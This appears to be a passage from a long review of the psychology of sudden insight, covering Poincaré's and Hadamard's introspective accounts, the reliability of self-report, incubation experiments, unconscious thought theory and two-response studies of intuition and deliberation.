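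Much of the explanation depends on that last condition, which the simulations described here don't test. The programmer can tell from a unit's label what the unit stands for, but the label doesn't by itself make the content available to the person whose mind the program models. A lack of labels doesn't prevent report either, because a brain might learn to translate a distributed pattern directly into words, as Smolensky assumed people do when they talk. The theory also links the intensity of an "aha" experience to a jump in confidence. This is a reasonable guess about when the experience occurs, but it doesn't explain why there is any phenomenal experience.

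In the sequence task, Curran and Keele (1993) separated participants who were more aware of the sequence from those who were less aware, and told a third group what the sequence was. Wilson and colleagues simulated the less aware group by making it harder for Clarion to form rules, the more aware group by making it easier, and the third group by writing the sequence into the upper level. The simulated reaction times followed the human pattern, which supports a link between explicit rules and speed. But Wilson and colleagues chose the settings according to how aware each group was in the experiment, so the match does not show that having rules made people aware. A stricter test would choose each participant's setting from their reaction times alone, and then check whether the rules Clarion forms are the ones the participant can state.

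## Scientists' reports of sudden ideas and the reliability of introspection

The four stages that Hélie and Sun simulated come from Graham Wallas, who drew on scientists' accounts of their own discoveries. Such accounts made unconscious production and conscious inspection seem plausible long before anyone could simulate them, but they are only as reliable as introspection, a person's ability to observe their own mind. The model also relies on introspection, because someone who inspects a thought has to know what the thought is, and sometimes where it came from.

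### Poincaré's explanation of sudden ideas

In *L'Invention Mathématique*, a 1908 lecture to psychologists in Paris, the mathematician Henri Poincaré described how he discovered what he called Fuchsian functions. For fifteen days he tried to prove that no such functions could exist. Then one evening he drank black coffee and couldn't sleep. He felt ideas collide until pairs of them locked together, and by morning he had established that one class of the functions did exist. His next step, finding a formula for them, was entirely deliberate.

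He then left his home in Caen on a geological excursion and forgot about mathematics. As he put his foot on the step of an omnibus in Coutances, it came to him that the transformations he had used to define the functions were identical to those of non-Euclidean geometry. He felt certain of this, carried on with his conversation and checked the result when he got home. Two more ideas came to him as suddenly, one on a cliff walk after unsuccessful work in arithmetic and the other in the street during his military service.

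Poincaré concluded that sudden ideas come only after days of apparently wasted effort, and that conscious work has to follow them. He found that the feeling of certainty that comes with them is usually right but sometimes deceived him, especially about ideas he had while half asleep in bed.

Poincaré thought that discovery is mostly a matter of choosing. Anyone can combine mathematical ideas, but nearly all the combinations are useless and there are far too many to examine. Yet the useless ones hardly ever came to his mind. He compared the inventor to an examiner who sees only the candidates who have passed an earlier test.

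Poincaré preferred to think that the unconscious combines ideas blindly, and that only combinations that appeal to a mathematician's sense of beauty become conscious. He supported this by observing that sudden ideas that turned out to be false would almost always have been elegant if true. He was reluctant to believe that the unconscious has good judgement and forms only promising combinations, because that would make it better than the conscious mind at a task where the conscious mind had failed.

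Blind combination would still be unlikely to produce anything good, so Poincaré proposed that earlier conscious work narrows the search. He pictured ideas as atoms hooked to a wall. Conscious effort unhooks some of them, and they keep moving after the effort stops, colliding with each other and with atoms still on the wall. Suppose a person has 1,000 ideas and has unhooked 20. There are 1,000 × 999 / 2 = 499,500 possible pairs. Of these, 980 × 979 / 2 = 479,710 contain no unhooked idea, which leaves 19,790, or about 4%, that could form.

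Poincaré's account includes both an unconscious inspection, which uses a feeling for elegance that he thought almost impossible to state as rules, and a conscious one, which uses the rules of mathematics. Production and inspection are therefore less cleanly divided than the model suggests. His atoms are also discrete items that join together, which makes them more like symbols than like Smolensky's patterns of activity, although he called the comparison of ideas to atoms very rough.

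*Incubated Cognition and Creativity* (Stokes, 2007) argues that the unconscious need not be either wise or blind. On this account, sustained attention to a problem changes the connections between neurons, and when attention relaxes, a wider range of associations can become active. This process needs no hidden self to choose among them, and it is much closer to Smolensky's intuitive processor than such a self would be.

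Poincaré added that unconscious work never produces the finished result of a long calculation, because applying strict rules takes attention and will. This claim is the best support in his lecture for pairing rules with consciousness, but it isn't true of everyone. The mathematician Jacques Hadamard, in *The Psychology of Invention in the Mathematical Field* (1945), quotes a letter from Ferrol, who was exceptionally good at mental calculation. Ferrol wrote that the answers to difficult questions came to him immediately and that he worked out afterwards how to reach them.

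### Hadamard's survey and Wallas's stages

The journal *L'Enseignement Mathématique* had already tried to collect such accounts systematically, with a questionnaire of more than 30 questions that included one about how the respondents had made their main discoveries. Poincaré said that most of the answers confirmed his conclusions. Hadamard criticized the survey because he found only one or two significant mathematicians among the respondents, and because it asked people how they had succeeded but never how they had failed.

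Hadamard's own survey of mathematicians born or living in America was mostly about the form their thoughts took. Practically all of them avoided both words and precise algebraic signs while doing research, and used vague images instead. Among the few exceptions, George Birkhoff pictured algebraic symbols and worked with them in his head, and George Pólya found that a decisive idea often came with a well-chosen word.

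Hadamard described his mental images for Euclid's proof that there is a prime number greater than 11. The proof multiplies 2, 3, 5, 7 and 11 to get 2,310, then adds 1. Dividing 2,311 by any of those five primes leaves a remainder of 1, so any prime that divides it must be greater than 11. As Hadamard went through these steps, he pictured a confused mass for the primes, a distant point for their product and another point a little beyond it. The images gave him no information about division, but they held the parts of the argument together. He reported that the images were fully conscious, while the steps of the argument stayed at the edge of awareness until he needed to state them.

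These reports don't fit a broad version of the format claim, in which conscious thought in general is symbolic. Symbols became important to Hadamard mainly when he checked a result, and even then he often wrote only parts of equations to see how they looked. If his reports are accurate, the claim is more plausible for formal checking than for conscious thinking as a whole.

Liljedahl credits Hadamard with turning Poincaré's ideas into a theory of stages, using an existing framework for creative work in general. That framework came from Wallas's 1926 book. The Marginalian's *The Art of Thought* (2013) reproduces several passages from the book. Wallas named the stages preparation, incubation, illumination (which Hélie and Sun call insight) and verification. He believed that involuntary mental events continue during incubation.

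*Remembering the Stages, Forgetting the Person* (2026) describes Wallas as widely cited yet poorly understood. His account is messier than a sequence of four stages. He wrote that the stages constantly overlap, so that someone can incubate one part of a problem while consciously checking another. He also thought the final flash completes a train of association that may have lasted for some time, after several unsuccessful ones. Some people sense that an idea is coming before they know what it is, which Wallas called intimation. Hadamard never experienced this, but a few of the people he asked had.

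### What the accounts leave out

Reports like Poincaré's are good evidence of how some ideas feel when they arrive. They are also reasonable evidence of the order of conscious events, which in his case was effort, a pause, an idea and a check. To that extent they support the order claim.

Poincaré had no access to what happened during the pause and inferred unconscious work from the suddenness of the result. Hadamard considered other explanations, such as that a rested mind works better, or that a person forgets a wrong approach that was blocking the right one. He accepted them for some discoveries but not for Poincaré's idea on the omnibus, because Poincaré was chatting at the time and the idea took less than a second. This argument shows only that Poincaré remembered no new work. He may have thought briefly about mathematics on the journey and then forgotten it. Experiments that control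 what people do during a break can separate these explanations better.

The accounts also have the usual weaknesses of testimony. Poincaré described events from more than 25 years earlier, and Hadamard admitted that his own memories from half a century before were not quite reliable. Hadamard also used a letter attributed to Mozart, in which the writer describes hearing whole compositions in his head at once. Historians generally regard the letter as a forgery.

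These reports also leave out failures, which is at least as serious a problem. Suppose 100 mathematicians each have a sudden idea on a walk, ten of the ideas are right, and only those ten people tell the story. Readers would conclude that sudden ideas are nearly always right, when 90% were wrong. They would also not hear from people who went for a walk and had no ideas.

Hadamard recorded some of his own failures, and several were failures of inspection. He once noticed that certain transformations combining space and time leave the equation for the propagation of light unchanged, but he dismissed them as obviously having no physical meaning. They later became the basis of Einstein's theory of relativity. Hadamard could recognise his mistake only because other people used the idea. If someone rejects a good idea that nobody else ever has, the error will go unrecorded.

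### Explaining one's own thoughts

In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people have little or no direct access to their higher mental processes. When people explain why they thought or did something, they mostly rely on general theories about what would plausibly cause it.

One of their examples is an experiment on insight by Norman Maier. Participants had to tie together two cords that hung from a ceiling, too far apart for a person to hold one and reach the other. The hardest solution was to fasten a weight to one cord and set it swinging. When participants were stuck, Maier walked past and casually set a cord in motion. They typically found this solution within 45 seconds, but fewer than a third mentioned the hint, even after persistent questioning. One participant, a psychology professor, said he had imagined monkeys swinging from trees.

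In one of Nisbett and Wilson's own studies, 52 shoppers chose the best of four pairs of stockings laid out in a row. The pairs were identical, but 40% chose the one on the far right and only 12% the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and almost everyone denied its influence when asked. In another study, people memorised word pairs and then named examples of various products. Pairs such as "ocean–moon" made them more likely to name Tide as a detergent. Overall, such pairs doubled the frequency of the expected answers from 10% to 20%. Participants seldom cited the word pairs and instead gave reasons such as Tide being the best-known brand.

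Nisbett and Wilson also described some of their experiments to observers who had not taken part, and asked what would influence the people in them. The observers' guesses closely resembled the participants' explanations. This is their best evidence that the participants were guessing too, though a participant with real access to a cause might give the same answer as an observer who guesses well.

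Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller (1978), in *Limits on Perception of Cognitive Processes*, objected that participants in many of these experiments saw only one condition, so they couldn't be expected to know how they would have behaved in another. Ben Newell and David Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious Influences on Decision Making*, suggested that shoppers in the stocking study may have examined the pairs from left to right and kept the latest pair unless it seemed worse than the one before. If so, they were right that they were comparing quality, and position mattered only because it determined which pair came last. These criticisms weaken the claim that people have almost no access to their reasons. Maier's experiment is harder to explain away, because the participants saw the cord move and soon used the idea.

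### Choice blindness

Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues tested people's explanations of their choices more directly in *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* (2005). They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. On some trials the experimenter then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for reasons. On three of these, the experimenter used a conjuring trick to hand over the rejected photograph instead.

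Participants noticed the switch at the time on only 13% of the 354 manipulated trials. The figure rises to at most 26% if it includes people who said afterwards that they had suspected something. Those who didn't notice gave reasons for a choice they hadn't made, and these were about as detailed and confident as their reasons for real choices. One man said he liked earrings, although the woman he had actually chosen wasn't wearing any.

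Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2010) later found a similar effect in a supermarket, where shoppers detected no more than a third of switches between two jams or two teas. The effect is therefore not limited to photographs of strangers. It shows that people can invent reasons without realising it, but their reasons for real choices may still be accurate, and an accurate reason could sound the same as an invented one.

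Claire Petitmengin and colleagues (2013), in *A Gap in Nisbett and Wilson's Findings?*, repeated the experiment with one change. Before some participants saw the photograph again, a trained interviewer helped them describe how they had made their choice. With this help they detected 80% of the switches. The interviews may have uncovered the participants' reasons or just strengthened their memory of the face. Either way, inspection seems to work much better when it starts soon after the event and focuses on what the person noticed.

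### Thinking aloud

Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, argued that the reliability of a report depends on how researchers obtain it. In their theory, people can accurately report information in working memory while they are attending to it. Saying their thoughts aloud as they occur should slow participants down without changing what they think. But if a researcher asks why they did something, the answer may depend on information they never attended to, in which case they have to infer it. Nisbett and Wilson asked many questions of this kind.

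Someone multiplying 24 by 36 aloud might say "four times six, twenty-four, carry the two", and a researcher could reliably conclude that they are multiplying the units first. The recording wouldn't show how "twenty-four" came to mind, because that step left only its result in working memory. Ericsson and Simon's defence therefore fits the modest awareness claim quite well, since it supports reports of the steps of inspection but gives no reason to trust reports about how an intuition arose.

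Mark Fox, Ericsson and Ryan Best (2011) reviewed 94 comparisons between people who spoke while doing a task and people who worked in silence, with almost 3,500 participants. Thinking aloud had practically no effect on accuracy (a correlation of −0.03). Asking people to explain themselves improved their performance, which suggests that explaining changed how they thought. Schooler's finding that talking impairs insight would be an important exception. Jessica Fleck and Robert Weisberg (2004) didn't find this impairment when people thought aloud about a classic insight problem, so the impairment may depend on the problem or the instructions.

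### Warmth ratings and the accuracy of "aha" answers

Janet Metcalfe and David Wiebe (1987), in *Intuition in Insight and Noninsight Problem Solving*, studied what people know about their own progress on a problem. Every 15 seconds, participants rated how "warm", or close to a solution, they felt on a scale from 1 to 7. In one insight problem, they had to explain how a prisoner escaped from a tower with a rope half as long as he needed by dividing it in half and tying the two parts together. He had unravelled it lengthwise. On algebra problems, ratings rose gradually as people approached the answer. On insight problems, ratings stayed fairly flat until people found the answer. People could also predict which algebra problems they would solve, but not which insight problems.

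Ratings of "warmth", or how close people feel to a solution, are better evidence than Poincaré's recollections because participants gave them as they worked and researchers also collected them from failed attempts. Metcalfe (1986) found that on insight problems a rising sense of warmth tended to precede a wrong answer. Flat ratings don't rule out unconscious processing or gradual progress toward the answer. Kenneth Bowers and colleagues (1990) showed people two sets of three words, only one of which had a word associated with all three. People who couldn't find that word still picked the correct set more often than chance, so they evidently had some information about the answer before they could say it.

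Sudden answers are often right, at least on laboratory puzzles. Carola Salvi and colleagues (2016), in *Insight Solutions Are Correct More Often Than Analytic Solutions*, asked people to report whether each answer had come suddenly or step by step. On puzzles that ask for a word linking three others, such as "sense, courtesy, place", about 94% of the sudden answers were correct, compared with 78% of the step-by-step answers. One reason may be that someone partway through an analysis can guess when time runs out, whereas someone waiting for an insight has nothing to offer.

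These figures probably also overstate the quality of unconscious production. Once "common" comes to mind, a participant can quickly see that it goes with all three words. Participants could have silently discarded many sudden ideas that failed this test, so the 94% probably describes ideas that had already passed some inspection.

False insights are easy to produce. Hilary Grimmer and colleagues (2022), in *Eliciting False Insights with Semantic Priming*, had people study lists of related words and then solve anagrams. Some anagrams looked like a word related to the list but were scrambled versions of a different word. People often gave the related word, which was wrong, and reported an "aha" experience with it. Ruben Laukkonen and colleagues (2020), in *The Dark Side of Eureka*, showed people factual claims in which one word was scrambled. People judged a claim more likely to be true if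 unscrambling the word had given them an "aha" feeling, although solving the anagram gave them no evidence for the claim.

A person can't tell from the feeling alone whether an idea came from a sound grasp of the problem or from a list of words they had just read. Often this does no harm, because the idea can be tested without knowing its origin. Maier's professor could credit his solution to an image of monkeys and still see that the swinging cord came within reach, and Poincaré's proofs would be valid even if he had done no unconscious work on them. But a manager who wonders whether her doubts about a job applicant come from his answers or his accent has a harder task, because if she is wrong about their source, her inspection of them will be wrong too.

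## Experiments on setting a problem aside

Psychologists study pauses like the one before Poincaré's idea on the omnibus by controlling which participants take a break from a problem, when they take it, and what they do during it. Psychologists call the break an incubation period, after Wallas's name for the stage.

In the standard design, delayed incubation, participants work on a problem for a set time, do something unrelated, and then return to the problem. A control group works on it for the same total time without a break, for example seven minutes in a row instead of five minutes before the break and two after. In a newer design, immediate incubation, participants start the unrelated task right after hearing the problem, before working on it.

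### How much a break helps

Taking a break from a problem usually helps a little. Sio and Ormerod (2009), in *Does incubation enhance problem solving?*, combined the results of earlier experiments and found a positive effect overall. Gilhooly (2016), in *Incubation and Intuition in Creative Problem Solving*, gives their average effect over 117 studies as d = 0.29, meaning that scores were 0.29 standard deviations higher with a break than without one. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person who took a break did better than about 61% of people who didn't.

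Setting a problem aside helped more on divergent tasks, which have many possible answers, than on word and visual puzzles that require an insight. People gained more from the break if they had worked longer beforehand, and less if they did something demanding during it. On word puzzles, doing an easy task during the break helped more than resting.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Exploration of impact of incubation on creativity*, combined 195 effects from 52 studies and found an average effect of d = 0.39 (95% confidence interval 0.25 to 0.53). They found no sign that the mental load of the break task mattered. The two reviews agree that breaks help but disagree about which breaks help most.

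### What could happen during a break

Breaks could help without any unconscious thinking. Gilhooly compares three explanations. On the unconscious work hypothesis, the mind goes on processing the problem while attention is elsewhere. On the intermittent conscious work hypothesis, participants sometimes think about the problem when they should be doing the other task. The third explanation, which Gilhooly calls beneficial forgetting and Hadamard had already considered, is that the break helps people forget a wrong approach.

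Stray conscious thoughts are hard to rule out because people may not remember having them. Kaplan and Davidson (1989), in *Hatching a Theory of Incubation Effects*, quote the scientist J. E. Teeple, who had sudden ideas while reading a detective story in a railway sleeping berth. He once checked the time and found that he had been looking at the same page for about 45 minutes. Kaplan and Davidson suggest that thoughts can pass through working memory too quickly for long-term memory to store them, leaving the person with an answer but no memory of working it out.

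Kaplan and Davidson believe that all step-by-step problem solving is conscious, whether or not people remember it. The only unconscious contributions they accept are forgetting and priming, which is when an experience makes something in memory easier to retrieve. In the legend of Archimedes, the rising bath water would have primed the idea of measuring a crown's volume by the water it displaces. He needn't have worked on the problem, even unconsciously, between giving up and getting into the bath.

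The three explanations lead to different predictions:

| | Break before any work on the problem | Performance on the break task | Break task that resembles the problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Unconscious work** | Helps | No clear prediction | Helps less, because both draw on the same mental resources |
| **Intermittent conscious work** | Can help | Gets worse | No clear prediction |
| **Beneficial forgetting** | Doesn't help | Stays the same | Helps more, because interference speeds up forgetting |

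### Uses for a brick

In *Don't Wait to Incubate*, Gilhooly, Georgiou and colleagues (2012) tested these predictions by asking 184 students to think of unusual uses for a brick. Some worked for five minutes, took a four-minute break, and worked for two more minutes. Others took the break first and then worked for seven minutes. Control groups worked for seven minutes without a break. During the breaks, participants solved anagrams or mentally rotated shapes. At the end, they circled the uses that had first occurred to them during the task.

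| Group | Average number of uses | Average number of new uses |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate break: control | 10.2 | 3.7 |
| Immediate break: anagrams | 14.3 | 6.2 |
| Immediate break: rotation | 14.4 | 7.2 |
| Delayed break: control | 9.8 | 3.1 |
| Delayed break: anagrams | 10.8 | 4.2 |
| Delayed break: rotation | 12.4 | 5.1 |

Forgetting can't explain why the immediate break helped, since people who haven't started on a problem have no wrong approaches to forget. The effect of the delayed break is weaker than it appears in the table. The two groups that took it already had about two-thirds of their lead in total uses before the break began, presumably by chance. In the two minutes after the break, they averaged 2.21 and 2.76 uses, compared with 1.85 for the control group.

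An immediate break might also help because doing any puzzle warms people up. But the control participants also did the anagrams and rotations, in random order, and those who did them before the brick task got no significant benefit. The control groups were small, so the comparison could have missed a modest warm-up effect.

To check whether participants consciously worked on the problem during the break, the researchers compared their scores on the break tasks with those of control participants who did the same tasks outside a break. If participants had been thinking about bricks, they should have solved fewer anagrams than the controls, but they did no worse. Those who concentrated harder on the break task should also have produced fewer uses afterwards, but six of the eight correlations went the other way, including the only significant one. Gilhooly also cites an experiment by Baird and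 colleagues (2012) that monitored people's thoughts during a break. How often they thought about the problem was unrelated to how well they did afterwards.

This evidence makes it less likely that participants consciously worked on the problem they had set aside, but does not rule it out. Able or motivated students tend to do well on both tasks, which could hide a trade-off between them. Participants also got only about four rotation problems right in four minutes, so a small loss of attention would have been hard to detect.

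The unconscious work hypothesis failed one test. Thinking of uses for a brick seems to be a verbal task, so rotating shapes should have made a better break than solving anagrams, but the difference wasn't significant. Gilhooly and colleagues suggest that the brick task may involve imagery as well as words. In a 2013 experiment that added a spatial problem, spatial breaks helped more with the verbal problem and verbal breaks with the spatial one. If breaks helped through forgetting, we would expect the opposite.

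The 2013 result makes the earlier check on stray thoughts harder to interpret. If unconscious work on the problem competes with a similar break task for the same resources, it could lower scores on that task, just as conscious work would. Normal anagram scores are therefore some evidence against both conscious and unconscious work, unless the break task takes priority and unconscious work uses only the remaining resources.

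Forgetting probably accounts for part of the benefit of delayed breaks. In an experiment by Steven Smith, people who had seen misleading cues were more likely to solve word problems after a break if they had forgotten the cues, and they forgot more during longer breaks. A break that works this way doesn't support the idea of unconscious production, because the mind produces nothing during the break.

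Experiments with immediate breaks are better evidence. They somewhat support the awareness claim, since people seem to start producing ideas without attending to the problem. They also fit the order claim, because deliberate work comes later. They don't test the control claim, because the researchers counted ideas and didn't study how participants accepted or rejected them.

Zhong and colleagues (2008) asked people to find a word that links three others. An immediate break didn't help them solve more of these puzzles, but when they failed, the missing word seemed more active in their memory than it was without a break. If so, unconscious work can bring an idea closer to awareness without making it conscious.

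### Conscious thought during the break

Yuan and Shen (2016), in a commentary on Gilhooly's review, accept that unconscious work takes place during breaks, but think conscious processing accompanies it throughout. They use this to explain why an easy task during a break can help more than rest or a demanding task. In their account, people who rest think about the problem only consciously, a demanding task leaves room only for unconscious processing, and an easy task allows both. They add that solving an insight problem requires people to suppress wrong ideas and update working memory, which association alone wouldn't do.

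Gilhooly (2017), in *Response*, objects that a period of conscious work on the problem is by definition not incubation. But the definition doesn't rule out conscious work during breaks, because people may think about a problem whatever researchers call the period. He also asks how participants could do the break task while consciously working on the problem. This objection is stronger, at least when the break task needs constant attention.

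Gilhooly suggests mind wandering as a possible compromise. In Baird's experiment, participants whose minds wandered more did better afterwards, even though thinking about the problem itself made no difference. When someone's mind wanders, automatic associations lead from one thought to the next, but the person is aware of the thoughts. If this is how breaks help, only the steps between thoughts are unconscious.

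### How unconscious work might select ideas

John Kounios and Mark Beeman illustrate one view of unconscious work with two employees solving a long anagram. The day-shift worker searches systematically and goes home without an answer. The night-shift worker continues the same search and phones when he finds the answer. Gilhooly doubts that the unconscious works like the night shift. To multiply 364 by 279, for example, people have to hold goals and intermediate results in working memory, and he thinks that anything active enough to be held there is necessarily conscious. He therefore thinks unconscious work is more likely to be spreading activation, in which activity in one memory increases activity in related ones.

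He also proposes a way for good ideas to reach consciousness without Poincaré's sense of beauty. After someone sets a problem aside, the goal of solving it stays active below the threshold of consciousness. If associations happen to activate a relevant idea, the goal and the idea strengthen each other until both become conscious.

A connectionist network would be well suited to this kind of production, but the brick experiments don't test that idea. Gilhooly's argument about multiplication also depends on the assumption that everything in working memory is conscious. People with a different view of working memory could accept his data and still believe that the unconscious follows rules.

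### Choosing a car

If unconscious thought can handle more information than conscious thought, people might make better decisions about complicated matters after thinking about something else. Dijksterhuis, Bos and colleagues (2006), in *On Making the Right Choice*, reported that they do. Participants read about four imaginary cars, each with either four or 12 attributes, such as good or poor mileage. The best car had 75% positive attributes, two others had 50%, and the worst had 25%. Participants then spent four minutes either thinking about the cars or solving anagrams, knowing they would have to choose a car afterwards.

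*Does unconscious thought improve complex decision making?* (Rey, Goldstein and Perruchet, 2009) reports that when cars had 12 attributes, 60% of participants who solved anagrams before choosing picked the best car, compared with 25% of those who deliberated, the rate expected from picking at random. When the cars had four attributes, people who deliberated generally chose well.

Dijksterhuis and colleagues explain this with their unconscious thought theory. In this theory, conscious thought can follow strict rules, such as not exceeding a maximum price, but can't take in much information at once. Unconscious thought is less precise but can combine a lot of information into an overall impression. It may conform to rules, but following them actively, as in arithmetic, takes conscious attention. The theory therefore includes a loose version of the format claim.

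Each group had only 18 to 22 people, so the difference between 60% and 25% amounts to about seven people. Rey and colleagues point out that the experiment had no group that chose immediately. Without one, we can't tell whether distraction helped or being made to deliberate for four minutes hurt. Dijksterhuis did include such a group in an earlier experiment about apartments, and it did worse than the distracted group.

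Dijksterhuis and colleagues also surveyed shoppers. IKEA customers who had thought little about their purchases were more satisfied a few weeks later than those who had thought a lot. The researchers called the first group unconscious thinkers, but had no evidence that these customers had thought about their furniture unconsciously.

Later attempts to repeat the laboratory result had mixed outcomes. In 2011, supporters of the theory concluded from a meta-analysis that the effect was real but depended on the conditions, such as whether the distracting task was a word search. Nieuwenstein, Wierenga and colleagues (2015), in *On making the right choice*, followed the supporters' recommendations in an experiment with 399 students. Each student chose once after deliberating and once after three minutes of word searches. The students picked the best option 58.2% of the time after deliberating and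 61.9% after the word searches, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

If we count only each student's first choice, the figures were 55.6% and 55.2%. These results were 7.83 times as likely if distraction has no effect as if it has the kind of effect its supporters had reported.

Nieuwenstein and colleagues also combined 61 published results, including their own. There was no significant difference between distraction and deliberation in 45 of them, while 12 favoured distraction and four favoured deliberation. The significant results in favour of distraction came from small studies, where chance has more influence. The average advantage of distraction was 0.15 standard deviations, or 0.018 after a correction for unfavourable results that probably went unpublished. This correction assumes that the results of small studies should spread evenly around the average, which may not be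 true, but the result of the large experiment doesn't depend on the correction.

Evidence from medicine doesn't resolve the doubts about unconscious thought theory. *A critical review and meta-analysis of the unconscious thought effect* (2015) describes the results of published attempts to show the effect in medical decisions as inconsistent. Dijksterhuis and Strick still defended the existence of unconscious thinking in a 2016 article.

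Students who could deliberate for as long as they liked took only 23 seconds on average. Nieuwenstein and colleagues suggest that people choose while reading about the options, then either remember their choice or look for reasons to support it. If so, people produce a choice before they deliberate, which fits the order claim, but they do so while paying attention to the cars. Deliberation would then change few choices, which would be evidence against the control claim in this task.

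The brick experiment could still succeed even though the car experiment failed. The brick task draws on knowledge people already have, and hearing the question might be enough to start retrieving it, whereas the complex car task requires participants to absorb 48 new facts. But Gilhooly and colleagues found their immediate effect in groups of 30, so the experiment needs repeating with hundreds of people before anyone relies on it much.

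### Pupil size and unconscious analysis

In *The Eyes as a Mirror of the Unconscious*, Laura Macchi and colleagues looked for a physical sign of unconscious work. People's pupils widen when they make a mental effort, so the researchers reasoned that if unconscious thinking also takes effort, it might affect pupil size during a break.

The experimenters used a puzzle about three boxes. One contains two white balls, one two black balls, and one a ball of each colour. The boxes have labels, but someone has rearranged them so that every label is wrong. The task is to work out what is in each box by taking out as few balls as possible.

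One ball is enough if it comes from the box labelled "one white, one black". If the ball is white, that box must contain two white balls, because its label is wrong. The box labelled "two black" can't contain two black balls or two white ones, so it contains one of each, and the last box contains two black balls.

Forty participants tried the puzzle for four minutes, did simple sums for eight minutes, and then unexpectedly got the puzzle again with no time limit. Another 42 people only did the sums. Nobody solved the puzzle before the break, but 11 people did afterwards. During the sums, the pupils of people who never solved the puzzle or never saw it shrank, probably because the sums became routine. The solvers' pupils stayed about the same size. Macchi and colleagues conclude that the solvers' minds kept working on the puzzle throughout the break, with effort but without awareness.

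The statistical evidence is thin, since the difference in how pupil size changed over time had a p-value of .048, just under the usual threshold of .05, and is based on 11 people. Pupil size can show a person's effort or arousal from moment to moment without interrupting them, but not what the effort is for or whether they are aware of it. Macchi and colleagues acknowledge that pupil size isn't specific to unconscious thought, but argue that conscious work on the puzzle would have made people worse at the sums.

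The groups didn't differ significantly on the sums, but the solvers did the fewest, averaging 211, compared with 219 for the non-solvers and 229 for the people who only did sums. The final questionnaire asked whether participants already knew the puzzle and how hard they found the sums, but apparently not whether they had thought about the boxes during the break. The solvers may also have been more engaged in general, and so kept trying hard at the sums, which would keep their pupils wide, and then at the puzzle.

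The experiment doesn't show that the break helped, because no group worked on the puzzle without a break. Macchi and colleagues cite better evidence from a different puzzle, which 46.8% of people solved after a break spent on similar sums, compared with 14.6% of a control group.

If Macchi and colleagues interpret the pupil data correctly, unconscious thought can't consist of association alone. Spreading activation should take little effort, whereas sustained, goal-directed effort is typical of Type 2 processing. The puzzle also requires a chain of eliminations, which would be hard to complete by moving between related ideas.

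But people may do only a small part of the solution unconsciously. In earlier work, Mosconi found that only 15% of people solved the original puzzle, but 60% did when he reworded it to mention the labels first. Many people can evidently do the eliminations once they pay attention to the labels. A break might just help them notice the labels, through priming or by weakening their focus on the balls, and they could then work out the rest consciously.

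Macchi and colleagues use "analytic" to mean grasping the crucial features of a problem, and they explicitly exclude working through it step by step. A network could grasp these features by settling into a new interpretation of the problem, without applying any rules. So even if larger experiments confirm the pupil result, it would be compatible with Smolensky's view that intuition is subsymbolic.

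## Experiments on first answers and later checking

To test whether people produce an answer first and inspect it afterwards, researchers need to know the answer people had before inspecting it. The car experiments couldn't show this, because participants chose only after they had finished thinking. Psychologists who study reasoning now often ask people to answer the same problem twice, once immediately and once after as much thought as they like.

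### Three models of intuition and checking

These experiments mostly use problems with a tempting wrong answer. Evans and Stanovich describe three experiments, published by Evans and two colleagues in 1983, in which people read short arguments and judged whether each conclusion followed from its premises. In one argument, the premises were that no addictive things are inexpensive and that some cigarettes are inexpensive, and the conclusion was that some addictive things are not cigarettes. This conclusion is believable, and 71% of people accepted it, but it doesn't follow. The premises show only that some cigarettes are not addictive.

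| People who accepted the conclusion | Believable | Unbelievable |
|---|---|---|
| **Valid argument** | 89% | 56% |
| **Invalid argument** | 71% | 10% |

On average, people accepted valid conclusions 32 percentage points more often than invalid ones, and believable conclusions 47 points more often than unbelievable ones. Kruglanski and Gigerenzer objected that such results show only a conflict between two rules, and Evans and Stanovich agree that the table alone doesn't establish two kinds of process. Their evidence for two kinds is that a tight deadline or a second task strengthens the effect of belief and weakens the effect of logic. If people were just guessing under these conditions, both effects would weaken.

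In a default-interventionist theory, Type 2 processing then has less chance to correct the default answer based on belief. In a parallel-competitive theory such as Sloman's, the slower process does not have time to finish. More recent hybrid theories drop the assumption that only the slow process can follow logic. They propose that Type 1 processing can produce several intuitions about a simple problem, one of which may agree with logic or probability. The strongest intuition becomes the first answer, and another of similar strength can prompt deliberation.

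| Theory | First answers under time pressure | People who end up correct | People who end up wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Default-interventionist** | Nearly always the tempting answer | Mostly changed their answer | May never notice a problem |
| **Parallel-competitive** | Mostly the tempting answer, because the slow process can't finish | Mostly changed their answer | Should feel drawn to both answers if they had time |
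| **Hybrid** | Sometimes correct | Often correct from the start | Often slower or less confident than on problems without a conflict |

All three theories allow inspection to change an answer. They disagree about how often a correct answer depends on it.

### Asking for two answers

Valerie Thompson and colleagues (2011) introduced the two-response method in four experiments, with 48 to 128 participants each. People gave the first answer that came to mind, rated how right it felt, and then had unlimited time to reconsider. When the first answer felt less right, they thought for longer and were more likely to change it. This supports a version of the control claim in which the amount of checking varies with how right the answer feels.

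However, people told to answer quickly can still deliberate for a few seconds. In four experiments, Bago and De Neys (2017), in *Fast logic*, made deliberation harder with a tight deadline, a memory task, or both. One type of problem they used was the base-rate problem. For example, a study includes 995 nurses and five doctors. Jo, one of the participants, lives in a luxury villa, speaks eloquently and cares a lot about her career. Is she more likely to be a nurse or a doctor? The description suggests a doctor, but the numbers strongly favour a nurse.

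The most informative figure from such an experiment is the share of correct final answers that were also correct at first. Suppose 30 people out of 100 end up with the right answer. If 25 of them first gave the tempting one, the share is 5/30, or 17%, and most of the 30 corrected themselves by checking. If 20 were right from the start, the share is 67%, and only ten did. Default-interventionist theories predict a low share, but Bago and De Neys often found correct answers among the first responses, given quickly and with high confidence.

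*The Smart System 1* (2019) reported seven studies of the bat-and-ball problem, the standard example of deliberation correcting intuition. Many people who gave the correct answer, "5 cents", after deliberating had already chosen it under time pressure and with their memory occupied. People who solve the problem are therefore often those whose intuition was already right. Most people still get it wrong, so intuition does not usually find the answer.

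Two features of the method could inflate the evidence for that conclusion. If the only options are 5 cents and 10 cents, half of guesses will be correct, and some people who guessed correctly will keep their answer. Participants also solve several problems, and deliberating about one could improve their quick answer to the next. Raoelison, Keime and De Neys (2021) tested the second possibility by varying whether people did the fast problems before, after, or mixed in with the slow ones. The order did not affect accuracy on the fast problems.

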